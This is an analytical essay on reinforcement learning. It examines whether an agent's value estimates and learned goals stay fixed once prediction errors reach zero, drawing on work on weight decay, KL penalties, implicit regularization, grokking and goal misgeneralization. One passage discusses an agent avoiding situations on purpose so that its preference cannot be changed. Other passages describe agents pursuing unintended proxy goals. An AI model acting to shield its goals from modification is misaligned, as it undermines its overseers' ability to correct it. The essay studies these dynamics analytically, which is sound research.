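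The entropy bonus may have helped by improving the formatting of answers, so the improvement does not show that the model became better at mathematics. The study attributes part of the gains from training on some single examples to better formatting. Two other models also improved with entropy alone, by 6 to 7 percentage points, but only during the first few steps. For the freezing argument, the size of the change matters more than its direction, because it shows that a regularizer can substantially change a model's behavior without a reward term.

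The same study trained the model on one problem with the full loss. Accuracy on that problem leveled off before step 100, but average performance on the test problems rose by another 3.4 percentage points by step 1,540. Without the entropy bonus, performance improved little after step 150. The bonus therefore seems to matter most once the reward provides little further training signal. But some groups may still have contained wrong answers, so the experiment does not isolate the bonus's effect when the advantage is exactly zero.

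The placement of a KL penalty or entropy term also matters in group-relative methods. If the designer subtracts the KL penalty from each answer's reward before normalization, equally correct answers can have different penalized rewards, and normalization magnifies the differences. *ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) puts an entropy-based term in the reward, but only for wrong answers. A group of only wrong answers can therefore have unequal rewards, while a group of only correct answers still has zero advantages.

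Many current recipes have no KL term. ExTra sets both the KL and entropy weights to zero, and it restores updates on all-correct groups by adding a bonus for answers that differ from earlier ones. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the KL penalty because the trained model and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of its two GPUs. Other methods discard groups whose answers all score the same, so a penalty cannot affect them in that batch. *LEEPS* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps such problems available for later, because a changed policy may get some answers right and others wrong.

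Removing the KL penalty can destabilize training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the penalty collapsed on tasks with a reward only at the end, and its error rate rose during training. The penalty in that paper was measured against a recent snapshot of the policy being trained. Such a penalty slows changes to the policy but doesn't keep it near any particular behavior, because the snapshot changes too. Shah and colleagues likewise found that a penalty could stabilize training when the answers came from outdated copies of the model.

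Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, call a constant KL weight of 0.001 the current standard and say that a model that never succeeds keeps the same parameters throughout training. These statements can both be true if the model starts out identical to its reference model and nothing else changes its parameters. Their model never found a path through large star-shaped graphs, even with three methods designed for sparse rewards. It learned to solve them only after they added smaller graphs to the training data that it could sometimes solve. Adding graphs with only two branches did not work, because the model learned to check two branches and stop.

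## Which changes later prediction errors undo

Interference, auxiliary losses and weight decay can all move a correct value estimate. The best defense of the freezing argument is that these changes do not last. Once an estimate is wrong, the agent's next visit to that situation produces a TD error that pushes the estimate back. In the brightness example, an auxiliary update lowered V(s) from 50 to 49.2, so the next visit would produce a TD error of 0.8 that raises the estimate. On this view, the parameters may keep changing throughout training, but the value estimates stay close to the correct values.

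### The pull toward correct values

In the two-weight example, one update on B lowered V(A) from its correct value of 1 to 0.82 and left V(B) at 0.3, still above its true value of 0. Suppose every later batch contains both states, and the episode ends after either one, with a reward of 1 after A and none after B. With a step size of 0.5, thirty of these batches correct both estimates to within about 0.01 of their true values.

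How fast the mistake shrinks depends on whether the two estimates are off in the same direction. If both are too high by the same amount, the mistake shrinks by 40% per batch, because correcting one estimate also helps correct the other. If one is too high and the other is too low by the same amount, the two corrections partly cancel, and the mistake shrinks by only 10% per batch.

For any linear model, the average TD update changes the weights' distance from the solution w\* according to

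w − w\* ← (I − ηA)(w − w\*)

where A is the matrix from the discussion of weight decay, which describes how the average update responds to each weight. Along a direction in which A has eigenvalue a, each step multiplies the distance by 1 − ηa. Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, use this matrix to predict which value functions a model learns quickly. Bootstrapping makes some eigenvalues very small. In the one-state loop with γ = 0.99, the error is only 1% of the estimate's distance from 100, so with η = 0.1 a displacement takes about 690 steps to halve. With a fixed target it would take about 7.

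Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features*, prove the reply's central claim for linear models with a fixed policy. They allow redundant features, so many different weight vectors can produce the same estimates. They prove that the weights approach a bounded set and that all weight vectors in this set give the same value estimates, except possibly in cases with zero probability. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features*, add the first rates at which the weights approach such a set.

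### What the correction needs

Later prediction errors can keep a mistake in check only if the agent keeps sampling the situation, and the mistake stays smaller when it samples more often. Suppose training on other situations raises the estimate for this one by 0.001 per update, and each sample of this one removes 10% of the accumulated mistake. The mistake levels off at about 0.1 if the agent samples the situation once every 10 updates, but at about 100 if it does so once every 10,000.

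Training also has to sample the states and actions that come afterwards, because a TD error compares an estimate only with the next one. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the value error for a state and action equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average Bellman error over the states and actions the policy visits from there, with later steps weighted less. Small Bellman errors along a trajectory can therefore add up to a large value error at its start.

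If the estimates for later states drift and nothing corrects them, training can spread the error to earlier states. Suppose square b in cliffworld is next to the goal and worth 50, and square a is one step earlier and worth −1 + 0.9 × 50 = 44. A Q-learning agent computes the target for a from the highest action estimate in b. If its estimate for an action it never takes in b drifts up to 60, the target for a becomes 53, and training moves the estimate for a from the correct value of 44 toward 53.

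The network must also be able to represent the right values. If A and B shared a single feature, so that V(A) = V(B) = w, then with equal training on both, w would settle at 0.5 and an error would remain in each state. Bordelon and colleagues show that any part of the value function the features cannot express acts as extra noise. Deep networks can usually represent far more than a single shared feature allows, but they can lose some of that ability during training, as some Atari agents did when their features collapsed.

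Finally, the update has to be stable. When training repeated a single transition in the first two-parameter example, the matrix A reduced to one number:

φ(s) · [φ(s) − γφ(s′)] = 5 − 0.9 × 10 = −4

With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the error by 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, matching the growth found earlier. A disturbance makes the error nonzero again, but the resulting update makes it larger.

### Different weights with the same predictions

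Even when all these conditions hold, the correction applies only to predictions that are tested during training. A large network can usually fit its training data with many different parameter settings, and those settings can produce different values for every other prediction.

Suppose a network computes the value of one situation as V = w₁w₂, and the target is always 1. The settings (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both have zero error, so predictions in this situation don't favor either one. But if the agent meets a new situation whose value the network computes as w₁ alone, the first setting gives a value of 1 and the second gives 2.

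Weight decay does favor one. With decay, the updates are

w₁ ← w₁ + η(δw₂ − λw₁)

w₂ ← w₂ + η(δw₁ − λw₂)

The imbalance between the two weights is D = w₁² − w₂². For small steps, the TD error adds 2ηδw₁w₂ to both squares, so it does not change D. Weight decay shrinks both squares, and therefore D, by a fraction 2ηλ per update. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, D halves about every 350 updates.

A network that starts at (2, 0.5) therefore moves toward equal weights. After 1,000 updates, w₁ has fallen to about 1.13, and it ends near 0.995. The estimate for the old situation stays between 0.99 and 1 because TD errors correct all but a small, persistent error caused by decay. The estimate for the new situation falls from 2 to about 1.

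Noise can move the network in the same direction without any decay. Suppose the reward is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so that the average target is still 1. Multiplying out the two updates with λ = 0 shows that each one changes the imbalance to exactly

D ← D(1 − η²δ²)

Because δ is squared, positive and negative errors both shrink the imbalance, even though their effects on V largely cancel. Here δ² averages about 1, so with η = 0.01 the imbalance halves about every 7,000 updates.

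This drift requires errors that are zero on average but not on every sample. If the reward were always 1 and V were exactly 1, δ would be zero on every sample, so the factor in the same formula would be 1 and the network would keep the setting (2, 0.5) forever. Random rewards, random transitions and a policy that varies its actions all produce nonzero errors on individual samples, even when the average error is zero.

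By contrast, in a linear model, every TD update at a state with features (1, 1) changes both weights equally, so noise in the target never changes the difference between them. In the product example, the gradient depends on the weights, so random errors can move the network along the set of weights that fit the data.

### Leftover spread and bias

Noise also keeps value estimates from converging exactly to the true values. Bordelon and colleagues calculate that, in linear TD learning with a constant learning rate, the average squared value error stops falling at a level proportional to ηγ²/B, where η is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor, and B is the number of episodes in each batch.

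The factor γ² comes from the random choice of the next state. The reward here depends only on the current state, so an agent with correct values still has an error equal to γ times the difference between the next state's value and the average over possible next states. With γ = 0 this error disappears, and a model with rich enough features reaches zero error even with a constant learning rate.

Bordelon and colleagues confirmed on Mountain Car that the plateau depends on learning rate and batch size, using fixed features to evaluate an already trained policy. The plateau disappears if the learning rate falls gradually, but if it falls too fast, the estimates approach the true values very slowly. Their theory does not cover networks that learn their own features, or agents whose policies change.

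With a constant step size, even the average of the parameters over time can differ from the solution. The product example has this bias when both weights are equal. An error of +δ multiplies each weight by 1 + ηδ, and an error of −δ multiplies it by 1 − ηδ, so one error of each sign leaves the weights slightly smaller. With η = 0.01 and the random reward above, V averages about 0.995 instead of 1.

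Lauand, Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2025), in *The case for and against fixed step-size*, prove that this bias and the average squared distance from the solution are both proportional to the step size for a broad class of algorithms. They find that averaging the parameters over time typically does not remove the bias in reinforcement learning, so they recommend a shrinking step size. Madhusudanarao and Singh (2026), in *Stationary Bias and Extrapolation in Nonlinear Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation*, extend the analysis to nonlinear algorithms that update two sets of variables at different speeds. Halving both step sizes halves the leading part of the bias, so a designer can cancel that part by doubling the average from the run with smaller steps and subtracting the average from the run with larger steps. Their theory assumes that the learner does not influence the data it receives, but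 an agent that acts on its own estimates does.

These results mostly support the reply that later prediction errors correct such changes. When the reply's conditions hold, the estimates in sampled situations stay within a distance that the designer can reduce.

### Implicit regularization in TD learning

Noise led to a harmless preference for equal weights in the product example, but the drift may be more damaging in deep Q-networks. In *DR3*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) studied which parameters noise moves a network toward after it has fitted its data. They worked on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains only on a fixed set of stored transitions.

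Their theorem concerns a network with many more parameters than data points, at a setting where the TD error is zero on every stored transition. The learning rate is small, and every update includes added random noise. The noise acts in the same directions in parameter space as the TD updates, and a further technical condition keeps those directions roughly aligned. The setting is stable if TD updates do not push the network away from it and if, in the directions that TD updates do not control, it is also a stationary point of a second quantity. When the accumulated noise is equally strong in all directions, that quantity is

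R(θ) = Σ [‖∇Q(s,a)‖² − γ∇Q(s,a) · ∇Q(s′,a′)]

where the sum runs over the stored transitions, and the gradient at the next step counts as fixed. Kumar and colleagues call R an implicit regularizer, because noisy training tends to reduce it although no designer added it to the loss.

The first term, which also appears in ordinary supervised learning, pushes toward small gradients. In the product example it equals w₁² + w₂², which is smallest, among weights whose product is 1, when the weights are equal. The second term, which occurs only in TD learning, is the kernel between each situation and the next. This term is subtracted, so training reduces R by making the kernel larger, and the drift therefore tends to increase interference between consecutive steps.

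TD errors return the network to zero error within about 1/η updates. The regularizer has a weight of η² instead of η, so the drift is much slower than this correction. In the product example, errors in V shrink within tens of updates, while the imbalance lasts for thousands.

The theorem assumes added noise. This fits cases such as random errors in the training targets, where predictions are right only on average. If every sampled error were zero and nothing else disturbed the parameters, the network would not change. The theorem therefore does not refute the strictest version of the freezing argument, in which every sampled error is zero, but it undermines the looser version, in which errors average zero.

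Kumar and colleagues measured the dot product of the features for consecutive state-action pairs, which is the last layer's contribution to the kernel. They call its growth feature co-adaptation. They trained networks in four ways on 1% of the experience that a deep Q-network had stored on two Atari games. The dot products kept rising under Q-learning even after the average Q-value had leveled off. They also rose under a form of TD learning that evaluates the policy that collected the data by averaging over the actions it might take next. They stayed low and steady under supervised training on actual returns and under SARSA, which bootstraps only from next actions recorded in the data.

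The theory explains the contrast with SARSA. If the next state-action pairs are also in the data, the first term of R limits the size of their gradients, so the network cannot keep lowering R by increasing the dot products. The first term does not limit these gradients if the pairs appear only in the targets.

Kumar and colleagues then started from well-performing networks with small dot products. On the game Asterix, they continued training with CQL, an offline algorithm that corrects for overestimated actions. The score fell from about 5,000 to about 2,000 within 100 iterations, although the training loss stayed generally small. When they added a penalty on the dot products, called DR3, the score fell only to about 4,300.

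The penalty also helped in larger comparisons. On 17 Atari games with 5% of the stored data, it raised CQL's normalized score, averaged over training, from 78 to 106. For REM, which trains an ensemble of Q-functions, the score rose from 26 to 60. Atari scores still declined from their peaks with the penalty, but less severely. On a medium-sized maze for a simulated four-legged robot, CQL scored 16 after 3 million updates without the penalty and 71 with it, although CQL's three runs varied widely.

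Co-adaptation can also prevent later updates from correcting errors. Kumar and colleagues prove that linear TD learning fails to converge if the sum of the dot products between consecutive features is at least 1/γ times the sum of the features' squared lengths. In the earlier runaway example, the dot product was 10, above the threshold of 5/0.9, or about 5.6. If a network's features drift past this threshold, its estimates may stay accurate for a while, but later updates can enlarge the next error instead of shrinking it.

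This is good evidence that networks can deteriorate while their measured error stays low, but weaker evidence that the implicit regularizer is responsible. The loss in these runs was small but not zero, and a penalty on dot products could help for other reasons. The analysis also leaves out agents that gather new data as they learn, which have another way to correct their mistakes.

### When the agent stops visiting

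An agent gets no TD errors from situations it no longer enters or actions it no longer takes, so nothing opposes drift in either case. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested what happens to an agent that cannot try out its own changing preferences. They were inspired by a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein linked two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movement. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

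In the forked tandem experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues trained DoubleDQN on an Atari game for part of a 200-million-step budget, then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing. The copy trained for the rest of the budget on data from the original's play, and the researchers regularly tested how well the copy played on its own. Because the two started with identical parameters, the copy at first learned from the same behavior it would have produced itself.

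The copy's performance nevertheless collapsed in all but the easiest games. The main exception was Pong, which has only three actions and many states where the choice of action makes no lasting difference. When the researchers froze the replay buffer instead, so that the copy trained on stored transitions from many recent policies, it deteriorated more slowly but in much the same way.

The copy next had an easier task, estimating the value of the original's fixed policy. It learned with SARSA in one test and with supervised training on actual returns, without bootstrapping, in another. Its estimates became accurate on the original's data. But when the copy chose the actions it rated highest, its performance still collapsed, because its estimates were badly wrong for actions the original rarely took.

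This is close to a direct counterexample to the correction reply. Errors corrected the estimates in situations that training sampled often, but because parameters are shared, those corrections also changed the estimates for rarely sampled actions. A few overestimates among those actions were enough to change what the agent did. However, the copy's training errors were not zero, and the researchers measured its play, not how far each initially correct estimate moved. The collapse is therefore evidence only about the local version of the freezing argument.

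Other variations fit the same explanation. Making the original act more randomly helped the copy maintain its performance, because it gave the copy more data on unusual actions. The collapse was much milder when the copy could retrain only the last layer. In a related set-up, both agents learned while playing, and one trained on a mixture of its own data and the other's. Its disadvantage shrank substantially when 10–20% of the data was its own and disappeared at 50%.

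That last result supports the reply for agents that act on their own estimates. If such an agent overrates an action, it tries the action, gets less than it expected, and lowers the estimate. Underestimates are not automatically corrected this way. Suppose two routes in cliffworld are worth 50 and 45, and the agent has learned both values correctly. Interference from long training elsewhere then lowers its estimate for the better route to 44. The agent now takes the other route and receives the 45 it predicts, so its error is zero every time and only exploration would reveal that the first route is still better.

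### Situations the agent avoids

An agent may also stay away from a situation on purpose, like the people in Byrnes's example who avoid an addictive drug so that it cannot change what they want. But avoidance blocks only the updates that experience in that situation would cause. Interference, auxiliary losses and weight decay can still change the agent's estimates for it, and by staying away, the agent avoids the errors that would correct them. Suppose an agent values entering a room at −20 and staying outside at 10, although the room would give it a reward of 50. If such drift lowers the estimate for the room to −60, the agent still stays out, and no error corrects the estimate. If drift raises it above 10, the agent goes in, receives the 50, and learns to return. Staying away therefore protects the original preference only while the drift is small or lowers the estimate.

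Designers can supply some of the missing errors by replaying stored experience, which lets the agent train on a situation without revisiting it. Replay works only for actions the agent has already taken, as the frozen-buffer experiment demonstrated, so an agent that has always avoided the room has no experience of it to replay.

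## When a changed value estimate is a changed goal

When drift raises an agent's value estimate for the room it has been avoiding until it walks in, we could say that the agent's goal has changed, or only that its estimate of the room has. Premise 4 of the freezing argument, that the value estimates or the parameters behind them carry the agent's goals, does not allow this distinction. Whether the premise is true depends on what a learned goal is, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that researchers have no established method for attributing goals to agents. There are at least three accounts of what a learned goal is.

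### Three accounts of a learned goal

On the value-ranking account, an agent's goal is the order in which its value estimates rank outcomes, so the goal changes when two outcomes swap places. The ranking must include only outcomes, not the situations leading to them, because the estimate for an intermediate situation also reflects how likely the agent is to succeed from there. For example, when the cliffworld agent learned that it sometimes slips, it lowered its estimates for the squares along the edge but still ranked the goal square highest. This account suits premise 4 best, since a critic whose parameters stay fixed has a fixed ranking.

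On the dispositional account, a goal is whatever the policy steers toward across many situations, including ones it never met in training. To test whether the goal has changed, we put the earlier and later agents in the same unfamiliar situations and compare where they end up. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make this idea of a goal precise by comparing how well an agent's path is explained by the pursuit of some reward and by a fixed rule that ignores rewards. In a small grid world, a path that led competently to the goal's former location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. A path from an agent that had memorized one route, and got stuck when it started elsewhere, had a probability of about 7%. The method needs a list of candidate rewards, and the calculation becomes intractable in larger worlds.

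On the planning account, a goal is an internal representation that the network uses to choose among plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence for such representations in an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and has no built-in model of its world. Simple classifiers could predict from the agent's activations which way it would later push a box off each square. The researchers then altered those activations to make the agent take a longer route than it otherwise would. In the last layer, this worked 99% of the time for the agent's own route and 81% for a box's route, compared with 28% and 4% for random alterations.

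The agent makes a new plan for every puzzle, so a plan is not a goal. A better candidate is whatever the plans start from. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that a similar network builds its plans forward from the boxes and backward from the target squares. On this account, the goal would change if the network began to build plans backward from something other than the target squares.

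Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the network selects plans using a quantity that differs from the reward. Each step in Sokoban reduces the reward by 0.1, but the activations that determine which of two paths the agent takes do not depend on path length. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path connects the box to the target first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer one. The critic probably estimates value by counting the squares on the planned path. If so, its predictions could be accurate even though the part of the network that selects the path uses a different measure.

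### Cases that separate the accounts

If every value estimate halves, the ranking stays the same, so an agent that always takes the highest-valued action makes the same choices. But a softmax agent with Q-values of 4 and 3 and a temperature of 1 would choose the better action 62% of the time instead of 73%, so it would pursue the same outcome less reliably. When an agent can quit at any time for a fixed value of 0, adding the same amount to every estimate for continuing can matter more. An agent whose highest estimate for continuing is −1 would quit, but adding 5 to those estimates would make it continue.

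Uneven shrinkage of value estimates can reverse a choice. Suppose the network computes the value of outcome A through a two-layer path, as 2 × 2 = 4, and the value of outcome B through a one-layer path, as 3. If weight decay shrinks every weight by 30%, A's value falls to 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96 and B's falls to 2.1. The order flips once the weights have shrunk by 25%, which takes about 9,600 steps with the AdamW settings used earlier.

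This can happen only if training has stopped sampling both outcomes, since TD errors would otherwise keep the estimates near 4 and 3. Suppose the agent faces the choice again after a long time on other tasks. It takes B, receives 3, and corrects only its estimate for B. The renewed TD errors have made the reversal more stable. The agent now has a different goal than it started with, on both the value-ranking and dispositional accounts.

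The policy can also change while the critic's estimates stay accurate, as when a KL penalty made an agent switch from usually going left to usually going right for the same reward. If left led to a red room and right to a blue one, the critic would value both rooms equally before and after the switch, but the agent would go from nearly always choosing the red room to usually choosing the blue one. Someone who looked only at value estimates would miss this change.

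In practice, value estimates more often change without the goal changing. DoubleDQN's preferred actions on Pong kept changing after its score had leveled off, but its goal was still to win.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding. If the reward model is systematically biased, a better world model helps the agent pursue the wrong thing more competently. On the planning account, the agent's improved beliefs about the world could change its behavior a great deal without changing its goal.

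### Equal reward, different goals

All three accounts leave open which goal an agent learns, because agents with different goals can earn the same reward in training. Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents learning an unintended goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The researchers always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training, then moved it to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skillfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the term beyond reinforcement learning and also requires that the system be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting.

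Something that is only useful for earning reward can also become a goal. One agent earned reward only by opening chests, which required keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports similar behavior in newer experiments, in which policies competently pursued a proxy goal that was not part of the training reward.

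*Reward is not the optimization target* explains why reward cannot determine which goal an agent learns. If the goal object is the only red thing in the training environment, selecting agents for reward selects them just as strongly for reaching red things.

The CoinRun agent's critic and policy learned different proxies. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. The critic seemed to value being at the end wall. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time the policy went through and kept moving right, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. On the value-ranking account, this agent's goal is to touch the wall, and on the dispositional account it is to go right. I think the dispositional account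 is more useful for an agent like this, which does not use its critic to choose actions, and premise 4 is false if it refers to the critic's estimates alone.

In the same experiment, a critic that assigns 10 to the coin and one that assigns 10 to the end wall would make the same correct prediction whenever the coin is at the wall. Neither would have any TD error there, so only the parts of the update that are not scaled by the error can favor one critic over the other.

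### Grokking

Weight decay can help replace one learned algorithm with another after a network has fitted its training data. The clearest evidence comes from supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers instead of from reward. A common task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number such as 113. A network often memorizes its training examples first, getting all of those right and most others wrong. Thousands of steps later, with no new data, it may start to get the others right too. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

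*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes grokking to competition between two mechanisms inside the network, one that memorizes answers and one that computes them. The memorizing mechanism develops faster, but it needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, while the computing mechanism does not. Once there are enough examples, the computing mechanism produces the same answers with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually shifts the network toward it.

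The theory led to a prediction that nobody had tested. If a network that has learned to compute the answers continues training on a small enough subset of the same examples, memorizing the answers becomes more efficient than computing them, and the network should go back to memorizing. As predicted, when the subset was below a critical size, accuracy on the remaining examples fell from 100% to nearly zero, regardless of the strength of the weight decay. This result is awkward for the freezing argument, because restricting the data to examples the network already answered correctly was enough to change how it worked.

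Varma and colleagues' result is not quite a case of zero error, because their loss keeps falling as correct answers become more confident, so its gradient never vanishes. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, uses squared error, which is closer to a critic's loss. Musat proves that, in the limit of very small steps and very weak weight decay, a network that has fitted its data stays near zero error while moving in whichever direction shrinks its weights fastest. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the same two phases, fitting the data and then shrinking the weights. In Musat's simplest example, a model multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight, adds the results, and trains only on 1 + 1 = 2. It quickly settles near weights of (0, 2), which give the right answer for that sum but give 2 instead of 4 for 3 + 1. Decay then moves the weights to about (1, 1), which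 can add any two numbers, while the answer to the training example barely changes.

A critic can change its ranking in the same way. Suppose a CoinRun critic detects the coin with a feature of strength 2 and the end wall with a feature of strength 1, so that V = 2w_coin + w_wall when both are present. The episode ends in this situation with a reward of 10. If the weights start at w_coin = 0 and w_wall = 10, the critic's prediction is correct, but it would assign 10 to the wall alone and 0 to the coin alone. We then train the critic on this situation using plain gradient descent with η = 0.1 and a weight decay of λ = 0.01.

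| Training steps | Coin and wall together | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| About 1,000 | 9.98 | 5 | 5 |
| Many thousands | 9.98 | 8 | 2 |

The TD error never exceeds about 0.02, but the critic ends up assigning more value to the coin than to the wall. Weight decay favors the coin only because its feature is stronger, so a smaller weight produces the same value estimate. If the wall had the stronger feature, the same process could shift the critic's value from the coin to the wall.

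Researchers still dispute how much grokking depends on weight decay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) varied the strength of the decay on modular addition, with ten runs at each setting. No run grokked at 0.01 or below. Every run grokked between 0.1 and 1.0, and the average time to grok fell from about 12,700 steps to 2,100 as decay increased. None grokked at 5.0, because the decay was too strong. The paper's theory predicts a delay inversely proportional to the decay, so some of the runs with weak decay may have ended too early. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives the same proportionality for linear models, where only decay changes the parameters along directions that leave the training predictions unchanged.

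*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) shows that delayed generalization can occur without weight decay. Varma and colleagues had already acknowledged such cases and suspected that gradient descent has a bias similar to that of weight decay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) identifies the effective learning rate as the decisive factor, which weight decay raises by shrinking the weights. In its experiments, raising the ordinary learning rate to 0.01 could trigger grokking at a chosen moment, but 0.001 was not enough.

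As with these networks, an agent's good predictions on the training data do not determine the mechanism that produces them. But none of these networks was an agent, an algorithm for addition is not a goal, and nobody has shown that weight decay replaces a trained agent's goal in this way.

### Goals during continued training

No experiment has measured an agent's goals while holding its TD error at zero. The closest study of how goals persist through further training is *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). Brown and Young used PPO to train 108 agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze. Most agents then trained for another 3 million steps on a second object. Afterwards, they tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

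The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly, although no maze in training had required a choice between two rewarded objects. Scores fitted to three quarters of the object pairs predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. The first goal also persisted through the second stage of training. An agent that learned to seek a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favored blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and the second goal's new feature much less, than it otherwise would have.

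Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the current goal's features until their sum reaches a set level. In a simplified version, that level is 6 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a blue diamond gives blue 3 and diamond 3. A red diamond is then worth 3, so training on it adds the missing 3, split equally between red and diamond. The agent finishes with blue at 3, diamond at 4.5 and red at 1.5. If it trained on the red diamond first, red would finish at 3 and blue at 1.5, reversing its preference between the colors.

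The shortfall corresponds to TD error here, and the weak value of red resembles Kamin's result with rats. This is good evidence for the idea behind the freezing argument, that what an agent already values can prevent it from learning to value something new. Training history also mattered. A version of the model that used only the last task predicted the preferred object 77% of the time, compared with 88% for the full model. Ignoring the order of the tasks lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

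However, the study does not show that goals stay fixed when errors vanish. The errors usually returned with the second task, as the agents' rewards often dropped at the switch. Each agent had only one random seed, and the model has no term like weight decay that could reduce the value of blue while the agent trains on something else.

Studies of internal features also provide suggestive but indirect evidence. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed a 1.5-billion-parameter language model through 13 checkpoints of training on mathematics. At every checkpoint they used the same sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into features that people can often interpret, so that the features stayed comparable. Only about ten features changed substantially. The ones that grew stronger mostly concerned layout, such as breaks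 between steps, and about 86% of that growth came in the first 50 training steps.

When Du and colleagues resumed training from an apparent plateau for another 2,000 steps, the share of problems the model solved, regardless of format, rose from 30% to 41%. The model was still able to learn after its training curve had flattened. But the study measured features of mathematical writing and did not test what the model would pursue in other settings. Bush and colleagues tracked a representation that guides choices, but only over the first 50 million of 250 million training steps, while it was still forming.

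CoinRun would suit the missing experiment. Researchers could train an agent with the coin always at the wall until its sampled errors were close to zero, then continue training with only weight decay or a KL penalty added. At intervals, they would move the coin in separate test levels and record where the agent went and which location its critic assigned the highest value.

### Random drift and steady pushes

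There are reasons to expect a well-established goal to survive the small changes that continue after errors reach zero. Changes in random directions mostly cancel. If each step changes the gap between two values by 0.0001 in a random direction, a gap of 0.5 typically takes about 25 million steps to close, compared with 5,000 if every step narrows it. A goal that affects behavior in many situations also tends to depend on many parameters, and any situation that training still samples will produce an error if the agent starts to pursue something else. The Pong agent and the persistent preference for blue diamonds are both consistent with this view.

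Weight decay and KL penalties push the network in a consistent direction. A KL penalty pulls it toward the reference policy's preferences, so a newly acquired goal can fade if it brings no extra reward. Whether that is good depends on the reference policy. Weight decay has no reference policy and favors the goal that the network can represent with the smallest weights, which may not be the one the designers intended.

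Weight decay can also protect what a network has learned. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) kept training networks long after they had grokked. Networks trained without weight decay eventually lost the ability to generalize, while those trained with a decay of 0.01 kept near-peak accuracy on new examples for a long time.

The speed of a parameter change matters as much as its direction. The modular-addition networks that took 12,700 steps to grok had a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1. At the much lower learning rates common for language models, the same change would take more than 12 million steps if the delay grew in proportion to the drop in learning rate. Small agents trained at higher learning rates for hundreds of millions of steps are not protected by such a long delay.
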